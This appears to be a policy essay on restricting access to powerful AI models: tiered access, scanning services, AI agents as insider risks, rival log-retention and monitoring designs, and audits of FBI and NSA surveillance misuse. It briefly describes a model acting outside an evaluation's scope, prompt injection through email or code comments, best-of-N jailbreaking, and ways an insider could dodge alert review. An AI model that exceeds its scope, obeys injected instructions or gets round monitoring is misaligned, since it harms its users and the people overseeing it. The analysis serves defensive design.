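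Anthropic's Fable and Mythos show how a developer can make one model available on different terms. When Anthropic launched version 5 of both in June 2026, it used classifiers to screen requests to Fable. These are separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. If a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model called Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. Members of Project Glasswing got Mythos, the same model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

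Anthropic planned a different combination for biologists, who would get the model without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones still on. This applies least privilege by subject, giving users only the access their field requires. A hacker who used a biologist's login would gain little from it, and biologists would keep everything they need for their work.

This design leaves the dangerous abilities in the model that everyone uses, where a jailbreak or a mistake in an account's settings could expose them. Days before the launch, Anthropic had written that it did not yet have safeguards robust enough for a general release, that to its knowledge no other developer did either, and that making safeguards both strong and precise was a major challenge. It then launched Fable with deliberately imprecise filters that sometimes caught harmless requests. The 2025 proposal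 also discussed training a smaller model with only the skills a defender needs. A failed filter would then expose less, but the method needed more research.

In the same June announcement, Anthropic said it planned to grant Mythos-class capabilities to many more organizations "for specific cyberdefense tasks". It did so in October through its three tiers, which divide users by type of work, as OpenAI's levels do. An organization can hold more than one tier. Anthropic advises giving the middle tier to attack testers, the highest only to the few people whose work the middle tier still blocks, and the lowest to other staff who do security work. It advises against giving anyone else access to a tier.

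A grant of access for a type of work is still much broader than a grant for one task. A grant for one task would also specify the system, the end date and what the user gets back.

### A bank that wants its own code scanned

Suppose a bank has 200 engineers and 300 code repositories, and wants to find the flaws in its own software. It could give every engineer an account with direct access to the model. Of Anthropic's three tiers, only the lowest has room for that many users. Or the bank could set up a scanning service:

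| | Direct access for 200 engineers | Scanning service |
|---|---|---|
| Who can prompt the model | All 200 | None of them |
| Which code it examines | Any code an engineer gives it | The bank's 300 repositories, without changing them |
| How long it lasts | Until someone closes the account | 30 days |
| What comes out | Any answer the safeguards allow | Flaws and suggested fixes, checked by five reviewers |
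| What a friend could do with a borrowed login | Use the model | Read the findings open to that engineer |

Anthropic's scanner returns findings without letting users prompt Mythos, so it already provides much of what the right-hand column lists. According to Anthropic, a scan does not give users access to Mythos anywhere else, so engineers fix the flaws with whatever models they already have. The bank would add the time limit and the five reviewers itself.

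The bank gives up some convenience, since an engineer can't ask a follow-up question about a puzzling result and the reviewers may become a bottleneck. In return, carelessness and lent logins do much less harm.

A malicious insider could still take the list of unpatched flaws. It may be more useful to an attacker than direct access to the model, because the work of finding the bank's weaknesses is already done. The suggested fixes are nearly as revealing, since each one points to the line that needs changing. The damage may also spread beyond the bank, because its repositories probably contain open-source components that thousands of other companies use. A new flaw in one of those components would help an attacker against all of them.

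The bank can limit how much of the list each person sees. Say the scan finds 600 flaws, spread evenly over the 300 repositories, and each engineer works on six repositories. If engineers see only the findings for their own code, each sees about 12 flaws. The five reviewers see all 600 unless the bank divides the repositories among them.

The bank can also keep its list of unfixed flaws short. If it can fix ten flaws a working day, 600 flaws take 60 days to clear, and a thief who steals the list in the first week gets nearly all of them. If the bank scans 30 repositories at a time and fixes the 60 flaws it finds before starting the next batch, the work still takes 60 days, but the list never holds more than 60 flaws. The bank would need to extend the 30-day limit or grant a new one for each batch. The drawback is that the worst flaw may be in the last batch and go unnoticed for nearly three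 calendar months, while a full scan would have let the bank fix it first. A reasonable compromise is to start with the systems that handle money or face the internet.

Because repairs are slow, this problem extends well beyond one bank. When Anthropic (2026) launched a free scanning service for open-source projects in October, it acknowledged that Glasswing partners had found many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. If scanning speeds up and repair does not, more unrepaired flaws will end up on more lists.

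Reviewing the output also creates a new position of trust. A reviewer could mark a serious flaw as a false alarm so that nobody fixes it, then sell it. The bank could require a second person to confirm each dismissal of a serious finding.

An insider could also misuse the scanner by copying another company's code into one of the bank's repositories, since the service would treat that code as the bank's own. To prevent this, someone other than the engineer who asks for a scan should approve additions to the list of repositories, and the reviewers should ask why code they don't recognize has appeared.

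### The cost to testers and defenders

Many evaluators would object that narrow access weakens their tests. A tester who can only send requests has time to try a limited number, and the result depends on which ones they choose. If the model fails at a task, the tester may not know whether it lacks the skill or was trained not to show it. Hurel and colleagues accept that restricted access can keep evaluators from finding risks. They also cite research showing that some developers give outsiders almost no access to unreleased models.

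Developers also have a reason to keep access narrow because a thorough evaluator may find something embarrassing, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a refusal on security grounds is honest. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access", including to internal components where appropriate, but neither the code nor the RUSI framework defines the term. The framework's matrix can help developers and evaluators discuss how risky a request is, but it can't settle whether the developer should grant it.

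The scanner also limits defenders, because it can't test whether an attacker could exploit a flaw, perhaps by combining it with two minor ones in other systems. Even users with direct access face limits. Anthropic warns members of its verification program that its safeguards still sometimes block work their tier permits.

Access can start narrow and widen when the work requires it. Most of the bank's 200 engineers need only a list of flaws in their own code. Five of its testers could also have direct access to the model to try the worst flaws on a copy of the system. An evaluator could start by sending the model requests, then ask to inspect its internals if the results are unclear. In each case, the extra access has a stated reason and an end date.

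This works only if the wider access comes quickly. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for its lowest tier in two days and for its middle tier in two weeks, though high demand is currently slowing middle-tier decisions. It sets no target for the highest tier. A bank under attack can't wait two weeks, so it should get its testers approved in advance and leave their access switched off until it needs them. Evaluators have less control over timing. If a developer grants them deeper access only a few days before release, they may have no time to use it.

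### When the user is a software agent

Software agents make it harder to work out what a person can reach. An agent that an engineer starts on a work computer often acts with the engineer's rights. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) notes that coding agents inherit developers' access to source code, sensitive data and cloud credentials, along with permission to run destructive commands. The engineer may need those rights for different jobs, but the agent has all of them during every job and can use them much faster than the engineer can.

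An agent may also go beyond what its user asked for. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 acted outside the intended scope of a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluation in July 2026. The evaluation had given the model internet access, which is no longer the institute's standard practice. Background checks on users cannot rule out this kind of behavior.

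Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that organizations should treat AI agents as possible insiders. They argue that insider risk requires authorized access and actions that do damage, whether intended or not, and that AI models now meet both conditions. They point out that most US government rules on insiders refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so an agency could comply without monitoring its AI agents. They recommend testing each model for harmful behavior in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls that would prevent harm even if the model got past both.

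The gap in the rules is real, but Pistillo and colleagues overstate the similarity when they call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. Much of their evidence comes from experiments designed to provoke bad behavior, and they accept that models may act differently in ordinary use. The two kinds of insider also call for different treatment. An organization can't deter an agent with the threat of prison, but it can test the same agent many times before giving it any access and record every step it takes afterward. It can also cut an agent's access rights to the minimum without causing the offense that this might cause a person.

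A good rule is to give an agent only the rights that its user has and the task requires. Suppose an engineer can read six repositories, change code in them and open a customer database. An agent that scans one repository for flaws needs to read that repository and write to a list of findings. It doesn't need the other five, the database or the internet. With these limits, the agent can do much less damage if it misunderstands its instructions or the engineer turns out to be malicious. AISI (2026) now applies the same principle to its own tests and says the test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

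A bank-wide scanning agent may need to read all 300 repositories, even though no single engineer has access to all of them. If it also answers questions from anyone on the staff, an engineer could learn about another team's unpatched flaws just by asking, without breaking into anything. The agent therefore has to check what the person asking is allowed to see, as well as what it can see itself.

Outsiders can also steer an agent by hiding instructions in material it reads. Hurel and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw that security researchers found in Microsoft's Copilot assistant in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot send private data to an attacker. Similarly, instructions hidden in a comment in the bank's code could make a scanning agent with internet access send an attacker its list of flaws. Without that access, the agent couldn't send the list, but hidden instructions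 could still make it leave a flaw out of its report. No limit on the agent's rights would prevent that, so the bank would have to catch the omission another way, for example by scanning a sample of the code again with a different model.

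## Who keeps and reads the logs of AI use

Even when a user's access is narrow, someone has to notice misuse, which requires a record of what the user asked the model and a reader who will act on it. In the summer of 2026, AI developers and their business customers disagreed over who should keep that record. Many customers had zero data retention, a contract term under which the developer discards requests and answers after processing them. In June, Anthropic stopped offering it for its most capable models, with few exceptions. OpenAI promised in August to keep offering it, and in September Anthropic announced a compromise that lets customers hold the records themselves.

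### Why checking each request alone misses misuse

Under zero data retention, automatic filters can still block a request, but they can't compare it with the same person's earlier requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* gives an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. A person asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and, in a later one, about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question is routine for a security worker, but together they may be preparation for an attack.

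Combining clues can make an attacker much easier to identify. As a rough calculation, suppose 1 in 10,000 users is preparing an attack, and attackers are three times as likely as other users to ask a certain kind of question. One such question raises the chance that the user is an attacker to about 3 in 10,000, which is too low to justify any action. Eight independent clues of the same strength raise it to about 40 percent, but a filter that discards each request after checking it can't combine clues from different requests.

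Other attacks rely on repetition. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker keeps rewording the same forbidden request, perhaps hundreds of times, until one version gets through. If each version has a 1 in 200 chance of success, 400 attempts have an 87 percent chance of at least one success. A filter that checks each request separately may block 399 and miss the one that works, while anyone who read all 400 together would immediately recognize the attack.

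Patterns over time can also reveal stolen credentials. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the attempted misuse the company saw in the months before September involved credentials taken from business customers. Anthropic gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how common this is.

Any system that looks for patterns over time has to keep something from earlier requests, as Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). He thinks the two companies disagree about how much raw content anyone needs beyond the warning signals, and about where the material for an investigation should be.

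How long to keep the logs is also debatable. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic argues for storing data for "a meaningful period of time" without showing that detection requires exactly 30 days. If an attacker spreads ten steps evenly over 100 days, any 30-day window contains only about three. In the calculation above, three clues give a probability of less than 0.3 percent. A longer window would catch attackers who work more slowly, but would also leave more confidential material in storage for someone to steal.

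### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required that prompts and answers be kept for 30 days for what it calls Covered Models, which now include every version of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In the standard arrangement, Anthropic stores this data, and automated systems search it for signs of misuse. By default, no Anthropic employee can read it. If the software flags something, one of a small group of approved reviewers can open the conversation through a controlled route, and a log that the reviewers cannot change records each access.

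Anthropic deletes the data automatically after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Anthropic's *API and data retention* allows the company to keep the prompts and answers from a flagged session for up to two years.

These rules also protect customers against insiders at Anthropic. A reviewer who can open flagged conversations from many companies might see unpatched flaws in all of their systems. The log makes it risky for a reviewer to browse out of curiosity or for profit if somebody checks it, but Anthropic does not say who does.

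On Google's Agent Platform and Amazon Bedrock, the cloud provider keeps the data, so Anthropic's reviewers may be unable to read it unless the customer or provider shares it.

In a risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt the company "especially if competitors do not follow", but called it essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. Its willingness to lose sales is some evidence that it believed this, but does not show that Anthropic itself had to hold the data.

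### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed its alternative in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), a week after the risk report. The company agreed that some dangers appear only across several interactions, but proposed to find them without letting its staff read any content. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that the Wall Street Journal saw the announcement as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers. Early testers included Microsoft and Databricks.

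Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consulting firm's summary of OpenAI's technical guide, explains how the records move:

1. An automatic classifier refers an interaction for further checks, or a sampling rule selects it.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and the answer and writes them to the customer's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft, where the record expires after 30 days. The customer must not set its storage to delete the record sooner.
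3. OpenAI keeps an index entry and a reference to where the record is, but no copy. If the customer uses its own encryption key, OpenAI's key alone cannot open the record.
4. Automated systems examine related interactions together.
5. If they find a problem, the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI gets only its category and severity.

OpenAI then decides from this limited signal whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate with its own records and may share some of them with OpenAI to appeal or to help with an inquiry.

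If the system's first step saves only interactions that a classifier refers or a sample includes, it could miss the early questions in Houze's example, because each looks harmless. A more sensitive classifier would save more of them, but customers would then have to store and protect records of a larger share of their ordinary work. Gogia seems right to describe the system as a way to detect abuse rather than a full record for investigators. He adds that OpenAI never claimed otherwise.

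OpenAI's current terms for developers also let it store customer content. OpenAI may tell a customer in writing that a model no longer qualifies for zero data retention, then keep the customer's content in encrypted logs that its staff may read only if the law requires it. A stricter version, called Safety Retention, applies when OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", and lets staff read content that its classifiers flag. OpenAI therefore treats human review as an exception for particular customers, while Anthropic's June rule made it possible for nearly all customers.

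OpenAI began introducing the system in phases on September 22, according to Convective. It also produced the technical white paper it had promised for that month, and its terms now refer customers to an appendix in that paper. OpenAI's own paper can explain the design, but customers would need an outside test to confirm that the software on OpenAI's servers matches that design.

In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, recommends two techniques that could help. Confidential computing hides data even from the people who operate the machine, and remote attestation uses cryptography to prove what software a computer is running. This proof is stronger evidence than an organization's own attestation because it doesn't rely on trusting the operator. But Tetali still counts appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges. Appeals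 are difficult because OpenAI has to decide whether it made a mistake about content it cannot see.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

About two weeks after OpenAI's preview, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Anthropic had designed it with more than 100 customers, including security chiefs from the largest US banks. A customer can choose any of three options: store the monitoring data in its own cloud account, encrypt the data with its own keys, and have only automated systems review the data at Anthropic.

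With all three switched on, Anthropic's software examines a rolling window of the customer's traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials and attempts to develop cyber or biological attack capabilities. It sends any flags to the customer, whose staff decide how to respond. Help Net Security points out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue.

Anthropic made a concession on who holds and reads the content, but it kept its view that somebody must store it. According to The Stack, customers still have to keep data that Anthropic's systems can monitor.

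Anthropic made a larger concession for the months before EFS was ready by letting eligible customers use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic can withdraw this permission from customers who misuse it. Some customers could avoid the retention that Anthropic had called essential a few weeks earlier. The risk is smaller because the permission does not extend to Mythos, and Fable keeps the safeguards that Anthropic relaxes for Mythos users.

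By early December, Anthropic listed EFS among its arrangements for the Claude API, which customers' software uses to reach the models. It is less clear how widely EFS is available on the other products and cloud platforms in the September announcement. Some features don't work with EFS; for example, Anthropic's service for hosting software agents won't run sessions for customers that use it.

Anthropic has not explained clearly what it learns when the software raises a flag. The announcement says that flags go "directly to the customer" and that no Anthropic employee has to review them. It does not say whether Anthropic also receives a category and severity, as OpenAI does. Under some zero-retention contracts, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its rules, so it probably receives at least that much under EFS. Otherwise the company would struggle to act against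 a customer that ignored every warning.

The two-year rule for flagged sessions adds to the uncertainty, because Anthropic applies it "regardless of arrangement", including zero data retention. If this includes EFS, Anthropic could hold the most sensitive conversations of a customer that chose EFS to avoid that. One customer that Anthropic quotes believes its logs "don't go anywhere else unless we want them to". Either the two-year rule has an exception for EFS, or the customer misunderstood what it was getting.

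### How the designs compare

The table assumes that the customer uses the zero-retention version of OpenAI's system with its own key, and all three options of EFS:

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the content | Anthropic, or the cloud provider on Bedrock and Google's platform | The customer | The customer |
| Who holds the keys | Normally the company that stores the content; eligible customers can add their own | The customer holds one that OpenAI needs | The customer |
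| Who sees an alert | Approved reviewers at Anthropic | The customer in full; OpenAI its category and severity | The customer; Anthropic's share is unclear |
| Who can cut off access | Anthropic, or the customer for its own users | OpenAI, or the customer for its own users | Anthropic, or the customer for its own users |
| Person or account | An account or key, unless each user has a separate one | The same; nothing suggests that OpenAI's signal names a person | The same; the customer may have to match accounts to people |

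None of the three designs guarantees that a record will identify an individual, since testers can share an API key and software agents can run under service accounts. Cognition, which sells AI agents that do software engineering, expects that under EFS its customers' identities "never leave our side". This protects privacy, but only Cognition or its customer could then work out which person was responsible.

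A customer may also have trouble matching users to their prompts and the answers they received. Its security tools can collect records of users' activity through Anthropic's Compliance API, but for the Claude Platform, which software developers use, those records don't include prompts or answers. To see that text, the security team would need its own log of requests or access to the monitoring data.

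### When the misuser reviews the alerts

Suppose a security analyst at a bank has permission to use a restricted model to test the bank's systems. Over three weeks, the analyst uses it to write an exploit for another bank's payment server, intending to sell it. The analyst and two colleagues take turns reviewing alerts from the AI systems. In the third week, the monitoring software links the requests and correctly raises an alert during the analyst's shift.

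Under the 30-day rule, the analyst can't delete Anthropic's copy of the logs or stop Anthropic's reviewer from reading it. If the requests name the other bank's server, the reviewer may recognize the problem immediately and suspend the account. If the requests describe only a type of server, the reviewer has to ask the analyst's bank whether this was an authorized test. Anthropic has not said publicly whom it would ask, and if the question goes to the security team's shared inbox, the analyst can reply that the test was authorized.

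The analyst might also find out about the review in advance. Eligible customers can add records that show when Anthropic gains access to their data. If a customer supplies its own encryption key, the cloud provider's audit log shows every operation Anthropic performs with that key. These features help honest customers check on Anthropic, but a security team often reads such logs, and the analyst could notice an unusual entry, stop, and remove evidence.

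With Private Safety Processing, the full alert goes to the bank, where the analyst marks it as an approved test. OpenAI still knows that its software found, for example, severe cyber activity. It can suspend the account without asking the analyst, but it can't read the requests to find out whether it should. Security testers probably set off many such alerts, so OpenAI would be reluctant to cut off a bank's defenders each time. The analyst's dismissal would not stand out among the others, since most alarms at any organization concern innocent people.

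OpenAI could switch the bank to Safety Retention, which would let OpenAI's staff read what its classifiers flag. But it must first notify the bank in writing, and if the analyst hears about the notice, they will probably stop the misuse before the first review. It is also unclear whether the new terms would let OpenAI read the previous three weeks of requests, which are in the bank's storage and encrypted with the bank's key.

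The analyst may be able to destroy those records. The bank must keep them for 30 days, but an administrator of the storage account could delete them sooner. OpenAI's index should still show that a record once existed, which would be evidence of tampering if OpenAI checked. Convective's summary describes the index but doesn't mention such a check. The bank can protect itself by using storage that nobody can erase early or by giving a different department control of the account.

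Under EFS, the software sends the flag to the bank and the analyst dismisses it. The outcome then depends on what Anthropic receives and keeps, which the company has not made clear. If Anthropic gets no signal, nobody outside the bank's security team knows that anything happened. If it gets the classifier's result, its position is much like OpenAI's. If it keeps the flagged conversation for up to two years, an investigator might recover the evidence even after the analyst has deleted the bank's copy.

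The bank can avoid part of this problem, because EFS doesn't force it to choose all three options. It could store the data in its own account and leave review by Anthropic's staff switched on. That would restore an outside reader but give up the privacy that attracted many banks to EFS.

EFS might also not apply to this analyst. Anthropic lets eligible organizations use EFS with Mythos 5.2, but its verification program for security professionals requires human review of automated flags. The bank's own reviewers may satisfy that requirement, in which case the analyst may be one of them. Otherwise, members of the program have to leave Anthropic's review on. OpenAI faces a similar question, since it warned in April that it might limit its most permissive models for customers with zero data retention.

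### The case for the customer's own reviewers

Banks, hospitals and law firms have good reasons to keep outsiders away from their logs. A lawyer's prompts may contain a client's secrets, and a bank's may reveal a merger before it is public. Some of Anthropic's customers work under rules about who may see such material, and already have employees with the training and clearance to read it. Storing their data with Anthropic would also have required these customers to notify their own customers and change contracts. According to The Next Web, data protection law also makes storage by the developer awkward for European companies to approve.

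The customer also knows what work it authorized. In the calculation at the start of this section, eight clues raised the probability of an attack to 40 percent because attackers asked such questions more often than other people. But honest professional testers ask the same questions. If each clue were equally common among attackers and honest testers, the probability would stay at 1 in 10,000 however many clues the software collected. A reviewer at the bank can see from the test schedule that nobody had permission to attack a payment server that week, but a reviewer at Anthropic would have to ask the bank.

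Having each customer store its own logs also limits the damage from a single breach. A developer that stores a month of prompts from hundreds of security teams has records of unpatched flaws that any spy agency would want. To get the same records from the customers, a thief would have to break into each one's systems separately. But some customers will protect their logs much less well than Anthropic would.

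### The case for a reviewer outside the organization

The same knowledge and authority make an insider on the reviewing team dangerous. Peter Williams oversaw the inquiry into his own thefts at Trenchant, and Jack Teixeira's colleagues kept much of what they knew from security officials. A bank may also hesitate to report that an employee misused a restricted model, because the whole bank could lose its access.

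An organization cannot always be trusted to police its own use of a model. A company that helps a government collect software flaws would not discipline an employee for doing what it asked. A small business with one security worker has a milder version of this problem, because that worker would have to review alerts about their own account.

An outsider, such as the model's developer, can also compare activity across customers. If thieves use stolen logins from six companies to work on one attack, each company sees only its own part, which may not look alarming. The developer's software may be able to connect the parts. OpenAI wants to detect people who coordinate across accounts, and Anthropic wants to compare data across time and accounts, but neither has explained whether its newer system can link records that belong to different customers. Encryption with separate keys may make linking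 records harder.

According to Gogia, zero data retention shifts the burden of investigating to the customer. Large banks, which were among the companies that asked for EFS, can probably do this work. But they are unusual, and a water company with a small IT department might receive the same alerts and have nobody free to read them outside working hours.

The outside reviewer doesn't always need to read the content. A developer could require each partner to name a second contact who does not report to the head of security, such as someone in internal audit. When the security team dismissed a severe alert, the developer would call the second contact, who could open the record at the partner and check it against the list of authorized tests. If 200 partners each dismissed one severe alert a week and each call took half an hour, the developer would need about 100 hours of staff time a week,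 or two to three full-time people.

This would probably have caught the analyst, unless the second contact was a friend or accepted the security team's explanation. It would not help if the partner's management approved of the misuse. The developer would also need to know that there was a severe alert and that somebody had dismissed it. OpenAI already receives the severity, so it would need only the customer's decision. Anthropic would first have to settle whether EFS notifies it of the alert at all.

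## What access logs achieved at the FBI, the NSA and in hospitals

Having an outsider read the logs helps only if reading them reduces misuse, and there seems to be no published test of that among users of restricted AI models. The best evidence comes from older systems at the FBI and the NSA, which hold large stores of intercepted messages, and at hospitals, which hold patient records. Many employees could use these systems to look up people they had no legitimate reason to look up.

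### How FBI employees misused a search tool

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies make American phone and internet companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. The agencies also collect messages that Americans send to those foreigners. Congress let the law expire in June 2026, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). Collection continues under a one-year certification that a surveillance court approved in March, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

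FBI employees don't need a warrant to search their agency's share of this data for a name, phone number or email address, even an American's. But they must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting the search will find some, and keep the search narrow. Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division, which is outside the FBI, review these searches and must report violations to the court.

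The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) gives the most detailed account of what went wrong. From about 2016, the division's lawyers found a growing number of improper searches. Some employees misunderstood the standard for searches. Others ran "batch jobs", which search for many names at once on a single justification, so one bad decision could produce thousands of violations. In 2018, the court found that the FBI's practices violated the surveillance law and the Fourth Amendment. It noted that the CIA and the NSA, unlike the FBI, made their staff explain in writing why they were searching for an American.

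In 2019, the FBI began asking employees to give a reason for their searches, but let them pick one from a menu. Recording searches and asking for a reason did not stop employees from searching, over the next two years, for people arrested during the 2020 protests, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The court later doubted that choosing from a menu amounted to a written statement of facts.

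### The changes from 2021 on

In June and August 2021, the FBI changed its two main search systems to exclude Section 702 data unless the employee chose to include it. The systems had previously included it by default to reduce the chance of missing a threat, and many employees had searched it without knowing.

The FBI also began requiring one of its lawyers to approve any batch of 100 or more searches, and extended this to all batches in 2023. In the fall of 2021, it replaced the menu with a blank field where employees had to write the facts behind each search about an American before they could see the results. Some found ways to see the results without writing anything, so since September 2023 employees have had to enter the reason before the system runs the search.

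The FBI added penalties in June 2023. An employee found negligent loses access until they retrain, and repeated negligence has heavier consequences. In April 2024, Congress wrote most of these rules into law. It also required a supervisor or lawyer to approve nearly every search about an American in advance, and the Justice Department to audit every such search.

The official counts fell enormously:

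| Year | FBI searches about Americans | Share of reviewed searches that failed the legal standard |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | Not given |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | About 9.4% |
| 2022 | 119,383 | 3.1% |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Not given |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Under 1%, from April 2024 to April 2025 |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Not given |

The years up to 2024 run from December to November. The 2025 count comes from the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) by ODNI, the office that coordinates US intelligence agencies.

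Audits also found better compliance. The FBI's internal auditors judged that 82 percent of sampled searches met the standard from April 2020 to March 2021, and 96 percent from July 2021 to March 2022. The samples included searches of data collected under individual court orders as well as under Section 702. Justice Department lawyers later reviewed all 9,089 searches from the year after the 2024 law that FBI employees had labeled as being about Americans. They found that 99.3 percent met the legal standard and 98.6 percent followed every rule, including those on approval and paperwork.

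More recent figures are similar. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, cites a rate of 98.5 percent from a report by the government's privacy board, and the government's fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* gives 98.9 percent.

### How much of the improvement was better conduct

Multiplying the number of searches by the failure rate gives roughly 279,000 improper searches in 2021 and 3,700 in 2022, a 75-fold drop. The number of searches fell by a factor of 25, while the failure rate fell only by a factor of three. One investigation into foreign hackers made the total number of searches unusually high in 2021, but the 2022 total was still only about a seventh of the 2020 total. The estimates of improper searches assume that the searches the lawyers reviewed were typical, which may not be true.

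The new default seems to have caused most of the drop in volume. In April 2022, the court called it the "only apparent explanation" for a steep decline over three months. Employees who had been searching this data by accident stopped, without having to become more careful. The default probably also explains part of the lower failure rate, because an accidental search is unlikely to have a good reason behind it.

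Most of the evidence for better conduct comes from later years. The default stayed the same after 2021, yet the failure rate fell from 3.1 percent in 2022 to under 1 percent after the 2024 law. The mistakes also became less serious. Of the 68 searches about Americans that failed the standard in the year after the law, 37 contained typing errors and 13 were too broad. The other 18, about 1 in 500 of all those reviewed, lacked enough facts to justify them.

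But lawyers were by then approving these searches in advance, so the low failure rate reflects the lawyers' judgment as well as the employees'. Employees may also have given up on doubtful searches. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General thought that written reasons, approvals, training, penalties and audits had all probably helped, but did not try to measure each one's effect. It also relied on the division's judgments without rechecking individual searches, and warned that one good year did not prove the problem was over.

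The rule on batches has clearer results. Reviewers traced tens of thousands of improper searches to batch jobs from 2019 through 2021. Since September 2023, when a lawyer's approval became mandatory for every batch, they have found two batches that failed the standard. Employees also ran fewer batches, 5 in the spring of 2025 compared with 51 in the spring of 2022. Approval therefore works partly by making people consider whether a large search is worth the trouble.

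### Searches that nobody counted

Some of the figures are hard to compare. The official totals leave out repeated searches for the same term, but the 9,089 searches that the lawyers reviewed may include them. This may partly explain why the lawyers' figure is higher than the official count for 2024, though the two also cover different months.

A more serious problem came to light in August 2024. The FBI's main system had a filter that let employees pick out the messages of one person who had been in contact with a target. Justice Department lawyers concluded that each use of the filter was a new search and had to follow the same rules as any other search. The system had not recorded these searches, so nobody could count them or check the reasons for them. The lawyers thought most would have met the standard, because each one narrowed an earlier search. The FBI switched the filter off in early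 2025 and restored it later that year, after changing the system to log its use.

The Brennan Center (2026), a policy institute that wants tighter limits on the program, argues that the true totals for 2024 and 2025 are unknown. It also says the court reportedly found a second unlogged tool in March 2026. Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) cites an unnamed person who said the judge had raised concerns about filtering tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies. The ruling is still secret, and the privacy group EPIC sued for its release on November 24.

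The Brennan Center is right that the official totals are minimums. Between 1,500 and 2,500 FBI employees searched the data in the year after the 2024 law. If 2,000 did, each would have had to run about 1,500 unlogged searches about Americans to bring the total back to the 2021 level, which is hard to believe. But about 57 each, or roughly one a week, would have brought it back to the 2022 level. The large drop after 2021 was therefore almost certainly real, while the later decline is less certain. If employees were already using the filter in 2022, that year's total is also too low, and the decline since then may be real.

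The small rise in 2025 is equally hard to interpret, because employees may have run more searches or the system may have started to log searches it had previously missed.

### Searches that employees were afraid to run

The count can also fall because employees are avoiding searches they should run. Several FBI and Justice Department officials were very worried about this and thought the FBI could miss a threat. They blamed the paperwork, repeated questions from two sets of auditors, and fear of the punishment some employees called "FISA jail". The Volokh Conspiracy notes that the privacy board had the same concern. None of the employees the inspector general interviewed said they were reluctant to search, though several had heard that colleagues were. Nobody has measured whether the FBI missed anything as a result.

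Employees had more to fear from the disciplinary process than from its usual outcome. By November 2024, the FBI had decided more than 800 cases under its new penalties and found negligence in six. It referred one further employee for investigation of possible reckless or deliberate misconduct. But some employees waited months for a decision. The inspector general found that they were not automatically suspended while they waited, whereas the fact sheet states that access stops immediately after any incident. If the FBI now suspends people over typing errors, they have a good reason to search less.

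One of the six negligent employees had labeled an American as a foreigner to avoid writing a reason for the search. Employees enter these labels themselves, and the labels determine whether the rules on searches about Americans apply. The lawyers reviewed 10,667 searches labeled as being about foreigners and found that 64 were about Americans. An auditor who checked only searches labeled as being about Americans would have missed these 64. Most of them seem to have been labeled wrongly by mistake, and one employee following old guidance accounted for 37 wrong labels found during the year.

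### Twelve cases of personal misuse at the NSA

The FBI's figures mostly concern careless or confused employees. For deliberate misuse, the best record is a letter that the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) sent to Senator Charles Grassley, three months after Edward Snowden's disclosures. It describes 12 confirmed cases since January 2003 in which people intentionally misused the agency's surveillance tools, mostly to spy on partners or former partners:

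| Who misused the tools, and on whom | When, and for how long if known | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian abroad, on a girlfriend | 2004 | Admitted in 2011, before a lie detector test |
| Civilian abroad, on a girlfriend | About a month in 2003 | Admitted in 2005, during a lie detector test and interview |
| Civilian abroad, on a number in her husband's phone | 2004 | Admitted the same year |
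| Civilian abroad, on nine women's numbers | About five years, 1998 to 2003 | A tip in 2003 |
| Civilian abroad, on three women | Between 2001 and 2003 | Found by the employee's agency, method not stated |
| Civilian abroad, on two foreigners | Not stated | A lie detector test |
| Civilian abroad, on a boyfriend and other foreigners | 2011 | Admitted the same year, during another investigation |
| Service member in the US, on a former girlfriend | One day in 2005 | An audit four days later |
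| Civilian in the US, on a girlfriend and another foreigner | Between 2005 and 2006 | The NSA's compliance office in 2006 |
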